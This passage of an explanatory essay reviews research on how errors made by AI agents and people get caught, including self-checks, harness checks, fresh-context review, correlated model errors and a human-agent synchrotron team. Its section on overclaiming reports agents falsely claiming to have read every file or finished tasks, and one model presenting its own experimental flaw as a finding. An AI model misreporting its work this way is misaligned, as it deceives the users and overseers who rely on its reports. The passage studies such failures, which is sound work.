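For each run, three language models identified the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the agent's first check after that. Luo and colleagues then repeated the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh computer and ran the official test to see whether the solution was correct. They could then compare the two results.

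In one run, an agent had to complete a proof that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. It wrote a full proof and ran it through a proof-checking program, which reported an error in one step. The agent corrected that step, ran the program again and finished. The final proof passed the official test.

Agents made some kind of check in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution, but even listing a folder to see whether a file existed counted as a check. The quality of the checks varied much more, as the table shows for three of the models.

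| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | Solutions that passed the check and were correct | Exposed errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

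Solutions that failed the check were wrong 92.7% of the time. A pass was much less informative. On average, about 32 of every 100 first solutions were correct, and the check passed about 29 of them. It also passed about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. A solution that passed therefore had a little over a 50% chance of being correct, up from about 32% before the check.

The stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of their errors, but these models may not be worse at checking, because their errors are probably subtler. A weak model's solution may often fail to run at all, which any check will reveal. The strong models were much better at repairing the errors their checks exposed, and across the ten models, the repair rate correlated closely with final success.

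The 61.4% covers errors that the first round of checking exposed, and agents may not have noticed all of them. Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if the check's output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first overlooked it. Agents must also have found other errors later, because final success rose by more than repairs of the exposed errors can explain.

Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. They let each model produce a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and then trained the original model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. The models' success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, perhaps because those runs showed the stronger model correcting the kinds of error it makes itself. Some of the improvement came from better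 first solutions, but more came from what the models did afterwards.

The study doesn't separate slips, lapses and mistakes, so we can't tell from it which of them these checks miss. But an agent can easily make the same mistake in its check as in its solution, as the bookkeeper did when they checked the archive against their own mistaken plan and found exactly the months they had meant to put there.

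### Unfinished work reported as finished

An agent can also finish without doing everything it was asked to do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. They gave an agent credit for a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's context.

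In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, read something from every file in only 47 of its 100 runs. The files fit within every model's context, so lack of room does not explain the omissions.

When agents left a review incomplete, they admitted it only about a fifth of the time. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects that the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

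An unread file isn't always a lapse, since the agent may have decided that a sample was enough. Smyth and colleagues deliberately did not try to infer what the agent intended. But unlike a person who wrongly remembers reading a file, the agent has a record of what it opened in its tool calls. In these runs, it either didn't consult that record or reported something different from what it showed.

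How often agents wrongly claim success depends on the task and the agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the system in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Agents that explicitly signalled completion had wrongly claimed to be done in 75.8% of their failures. In the robot-control tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrongly claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts. These tasks required agents to state whether they had succeeded, which may have made them consider the question more carefully.

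### Checks written in advance

A harness can run some checks without relying on the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested simple programs that inspect an agent's run. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another checks whether the agent made every tool call the task required.

The check of totals caught 60% of failed runs. Adding the check for required calls raised this to 96%, and neither check raised a false alarm in 63 correct runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, so they needed testing on new ones. On 120 later runs, the unchanged check of totals caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 correct runs. With so few correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

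The large gap between the two figures shows why forgotten steps need a separate check. Suppose an agent has to add up invoices from four suppliers but looks up only three. If it adds those three correctly, the total will agree with everything the agent has seen. Only a program written to expect four lookups can detect that one is missing.

Both checks work without the right answer, but they require some knowledge of the task. The first requires knowing which tool results belong in the total and how to combine them. The second needs a list of the required calls, which is easy to write for a monthly report but much harder for a request like "find out why our website is slow", where the necessary steps depend on what the agent discovers.

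Some checks require much less information. In another 30 runs, seven agents stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program caught all seven, with no false alarms, by checking only whether the last step was empty or an unanswered tool call.

Dubey also tested what to do after a check fails. The harness returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered information, to continue from there. Retrying alone repaired 16% of the wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, and success across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent the details of the discrepancy, which often included the correct total, worked no better than naming the check. The agents could evidently do much of the work correctly once they knew which check had failed.

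These agents ran on small models and did fairly uniform tasks, so the 93% may not hold for stronger agents on more varied tasks. The checks also can't detect a plausible but wrong value from a tool, because the agent's total will be consistent with it.

For a similar reason, checking against a list of required calls catches lapses but usually not mistakes. If the list says "archive the invoices" and "email the accountant", an agent that forgets the email will fail the check, but one that archives January to December and sends the email will pass, because it has made both calls. The owner could catch this mistake too by adding the correct dates to the list, but they would first have to realise that "last year" could be misunderstood, and could then have put the dates in the request instead.

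## Errors caught by another person or another model

The owner who asked for last year's invoices could notice the wrong archive within seconds. The bookkeeper sees nothing wrong with a folder that runs from January to December, but the owner can compare it with the year they meant.

Blavier and colleagues, drawing on Sellen, explain why people sometimes need someone else to point out an error. A person may miss the error while acting because they are monitoring the wrong aspect of the action, as Norman's van driver was. They may then miss it in the result because the result is hard to see, or because they don't know the task well enough to know precisely what to expect. Another person may be watching a different aspect or have a clearer idea of the goal.

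Outsiders also have no earlier explanation to defend. This is probably why the operators in Woods's simulated emergencies needed a newcomer to correct their diagnoses. A colleague who arrives partway through a problem has to ask what is going on, and may draw a different conclusion from the same evidence.

### When outsiders succeed

In 1997, Doireau, Wioland and Amalberti studied how well outsiders detect piloting errors. Blavier and colleagues report that the outsiders detected about 30% of the errors. They did better if they were experts, if the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and if they were watching when it happened. Outsiders who detected an error were convinced they were right, especially if they were experts. But the detection rate doesn't measure how often outsiders are equally convinced of an error that isn't there.

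These outsiders caught 30% of the errors, a much lower rate than people in the laboratory studies achieved with their own errors, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison. But the outsiders were better at detecting mistakes, which people often miss in their own work. So an outsider who catches fewer errors than the actor may still catch some that the actor never would.

A colleague who watches the work from the start can see errors as they happen, but may have accepted the same explanation as the person doing it. A colleague who arrives later has a fresh view, but can judge only the evidence that remains. If a pilot briefly selected the wrong mode and then changed it, someone who arrives ten minutes later may find no trace of the error. A late reviewer of an agent's work misses less, because the trajectory preserves every command and result.

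Some teams arrange their work so that people can notice one another's errors. In 1995, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how navigation teams on US Navy ships worked out their position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and reported them over a shared telephone line, and a colleague drew them as lines on a chart. If one measurement was badly wrong, the lines didn't meet near a single point. The person at the chart, who had often done the measuring job earlier in their career, could therefore notice an error by someone out of sight.

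In aviation, someone else often knows the goal better than the person acting. An air traffic controller who clears an aircraft to 8,000 feet still knows the correct altitude if the pilot mishears it. This helps explain why controllers noticed more than half of the errors in Alexander's reports.

### What an outsider doesn't know

An outsider usually can't see what a person intended. Someone watching a person make tea, for example, usually can't tell that they meant to make coffee. When a van driver made a request about the window but meant the mirror, the passenger could tell that the request was odd, but not what the driver meant.

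To detect a slip, an outsider usually has to know the plan. Suppose the bookkeeper means to move the invoices to the folder for 2025 but moves them to the one for 2024. A colleague who doesn't know which folder the bookkeeper meant sees a folder full of invoices, as they would expect. To detect a mistake, the colleague has to know what the owner wanted but doesn't need to know the bookkeeper's plan.

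Knowing someone's plan may make a mistake in it harder to notice. If a bookkeeper says "I'm archiving January to December, could you check that I've got everything?", a colleague will probably count the months and find all twelve, without asking whether all twelve should be archived. Pilots reduce this problem by reading each clearance back to the controller, who can then compare what the pilot believes with the clearance they gave.

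### What counts as "another" for a model

A colleague has a different education from the bookkeeper, has seen different documents that day, and has no plan of their own to defend. A developer can vary each of these separately when the reviewer is a model. The table shows four possible reviewers for an agent's work.

| Reviewer | What it has in common with the agent | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | Training and general knowledge | It has not seen the plan or the earlier reasoning |
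| A copy of the model with another role | Training and general knowledge | Its instructions, and often the tool results it has seen |
| A different model | Probably much of the training data | The parameters, and perhaps the training methods |
| A person | Whatever they learn from the agent's own account | Almost everything else, including knowledge of the goal that nobody wrote down |

A fresh context should help if an agent's own earlier text keeps it from noticing an error. The self-correction blind spot is one reason to expect this, since models corrected planted errors much more often when the errors appeared in a user's message than in their own output. In *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, models also often rated an action they had just taken as less risky than the same action when it wasn't presented as theirs.

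A fresh context won't help a model catch an error that it learned in training. If it learned that a financial year always ends in December, it will still treat that as true in a new session. A different model might catch the error, and an accountant certainly would.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session than in the one that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. For example, one program counted Saturdays as working days, and one script credited OpenAI with a technology that Anthropic had created.

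The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways, three times each. Software compared the reported problems with the planted errors by location, wording and type. In the table, F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
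| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). It did not do clearly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the errors. Its difference from a fresh session that also saw the request was borderline (p = 0.057).

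An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the broader claim after finding two problems. The advantage had come from the first run, in which the fresh session's F1 was 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs. Also, in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have come from the model's reviews. Song excluded that run, but including it would have made all three differences statistically significant.

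Even the remaining result is uncertain because the reviews were in different languages. The model reviewed in Korean when it continued the original session and in English when it started afresh. It may reason better in English, but the matching software compared its reports with Korean descriptions, so the English reviews could have received less credit than they deserved. We can't tell which effect was larger.

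Planted errors also make this a poor test of whether a fresh context helps a model find its own mistakes. The model did not produce these errors itself, so its history contained no false belief that could have led to them. An error caused by a misunderstanding could be harder to find in the same session, but a fresh session might have the same misunderstanding. Tsui's small models, for instance, caught few of their own uncorrected errors even when the errors appeared to be a user's.

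The experiment also doesn't show that a reviewer is better off without the original request. A reviewer can find a wrong date calculation in a program without knowing who asked for it, but can't tell from the archive of invoices alone that the owner meant the financial year.

Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the summary that did not match the tables. A later session that concentrated on the references found that seven of the 15 entries had wrong or invented author names and that three works were missing from the list. The earlier session had missed all of these. Both sessions were fresh, so the later one's focus on the references is the more likely explanation.

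### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second review helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and each of two reviewers catches half. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches half of the 50 errors that the first one missed, and 25 remain. If both miss the same 50, all 50 remain. If each catches exactly the errors the other misses, none remain.

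For cases in between, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses:

share remaining = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, the share that both miss is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves 37.5% of the errors uncaught. If each reviewer misses 73%, roughly as in Song's fresh sessions, two reviews would leave 53% of the errors if the misses were independent and 73% if they were identical.

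Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers don't influence each other and have different training, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of 50 easy errors and 10% of 50 hard ones, so each catches half of the 100 errors overall. Together they miss an average of 0.5 easy errors (50 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 40.5 hard ones (50 × 0.9 × 0.9). That leaves 41 errors, instead of the 25 that would remain on average if each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of catching every error.

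Copies of one model probably do worse than this at catching each other's errors. Many of an agent's errors are ones its model is prone to making. If the agent made an error because its model lacked some knowledge, the reviewing copy lacks it too.

### How often models make the same errors

Different models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were both more accurate.

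The tendency of accurate models to share errors is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the best models available. One explanation is that good models have stopped making the easy errors, and the errors left are ones they are all prone to make. Another is that some of the official answers are wrong, so the test would count a shared error when two accurate models agree on the right answer.

How well one model catches another's errors can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer difficult science questions five times each, then scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Across four pairs of models, the score ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. The models in a high-scoring pair would often confirm each other's errors, so a low-scoring pair would be more useful for checking.

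In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four answered 172 of them (5.7%) incorrectly. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors (0.49⁴ ≈ 0.057), which is close to chance. Comparing the models' answers would not reveal these errors, because all four gave the same answer.

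*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15% if their errors correlate at 0.77, but by about 53% if they correlate at 0.2.

The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison isn't exact. A surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others. But the gap is large, and leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the correlation.

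None of these studies had models review each other's work. Still, a model that would give a wrong answer itself is unlikely to flag that answer as wrong when another model gives it.

### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer can also fail by being too generous. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models rated their own writing and judgements more highly than those of other models. It notes that some of these higher ratings may be deserved, since a model's own output may be better.

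Asking a model to compare its own output with work known to be better would avoid that problem. People still outdo models at many tasks, so such work exists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. If one of these models preferred its own output to work that met the standard, quality couldn't explain the preference.

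Even then, the model may favour the work because it fits the model's taste, not because the work is its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests that included designing a graphic. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple one. A model that thinks more information makes a chart better would draw the cluttered chart and also prefer it in a comparison, even if it didn't know who had drawn either.

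We can separate the two explanations by changing only the label on a piece of work. *The Quiet Bundling* ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and found no meaningful evidence that they gave higher grades to code labelled as their own company's. Both gave somewhat higher grades when told that a person had written the code.

If models prefer their own work because they judge it by the same flawed standard they used to produce it, hiding the author won't help, and the reviewer needs a different standard. In the same round of tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff recognised that a flaw in the experiment had caused them.

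### A scientist and a team of agents

Most of these studies used questions or tasks chosen as tests. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records who caught whose errors during real work at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, one scientist and a team of agents mapped how tiny rods and other particles had arranged themselves in thin films.

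The scientist gave instructions to a lead agent, which passed tasks to four specialists. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one wrote reports and drew live plots. They all ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so they were copies of one model with different roles.

After the sessions, another Claude model identified 392 corrections in the messages, meaning cases where a participant showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. The table gives totals across the three sessions and leaves out 36 corrections for which no message had introduced the error.

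| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 (10%) | – | 14 (67%) | 5 (24%) |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 (46%) | 27 (14%) | – | 75 (39%) |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 (27%) | 26 (18%) | 66 (46%) | 14 (10%) |

In 59% to 68% of the corrections, depending on the session, two or more participants had a part in making, catching or repairing the error. One participant made, caught and repaired the error in 7% to 13%. In 32% to 41%, there was nothing to repair because the error was a wrong statement, such as a misread result.

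Like the figures from Sellen's diaries, these are shares of the errors that somebody noticed, not detection rates. An error that every copy of the model was prone to miss would appear in the table only if the scientist caught it. The audit also missed errors that agents corrected in their own reasoning before sending a message, so it probably understates how many errors the agents caught themselves.

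A model did the audit's labelling, so the audit's reliability matters too. Two OpenAI models accepted 84% and 79% of its accounts of who had made, caught and repaired each error. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they make the same errors, but a person who checked 21 of the accounts accepted 18. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the corrections that both OpenAI models accepted, the share involving two or more participants was almost the same, at 58% to 70%.

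Other agents caught 155 of the 335 errors that agents made, or 46%. This result is much more encouraging for copies of a single model than that of Song's experiment, probably because the agents had different information. A specialist that had written and run a program could correct the lead agent's false statement about it. In Song's experiment, the fresh reviewer had no information that the original session lacked.

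The middle session supports this explanation. The lead agent had a smaller context there, and the harness had to condense it 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions. The lead agent caught 36% of its own errors, compared with 47% in the first session and 58% in the last. The specialists caught 59%, about twice their share in the other sessions, apparently because they still had details that the lead agent had lost.

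The agents caught the scientist's errors by checking files, code and calibration data. Most of these errors were slips, misread statuses or rough estimates. The lead agent caught the scientist naming the wrong data folder and giving a value that was off by a factor of ten. When the scientist said that no data had come in yet, the lead agent pointed to the files on the disk. The analysis agent used a calibration measurement to show that the scientist's figure for the sample-to-detector distance was inaccurate.

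The scientist tended to catch errors by checking whether plots made physical sense. Once, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted toward areas with the wrong arrangement of rods, and the agents then found a bias in how they chose positions. The scientist also noticed that the software had assigned directions to rods in places where the data contained no valid signal.

In another case, the scientist wanted the agents to measure at finer intervals, down to 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was correct. But the scientist saw on the plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, because the program wasn't applying the setting. The specialist that chose the positions then corrected the code.

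The scientist wrote less than 1% of the tokens in the sessions but caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%. The agents made almost all of the repairs. According to the audit, the scientist made only one, to the program that connected the agents to the instrument.
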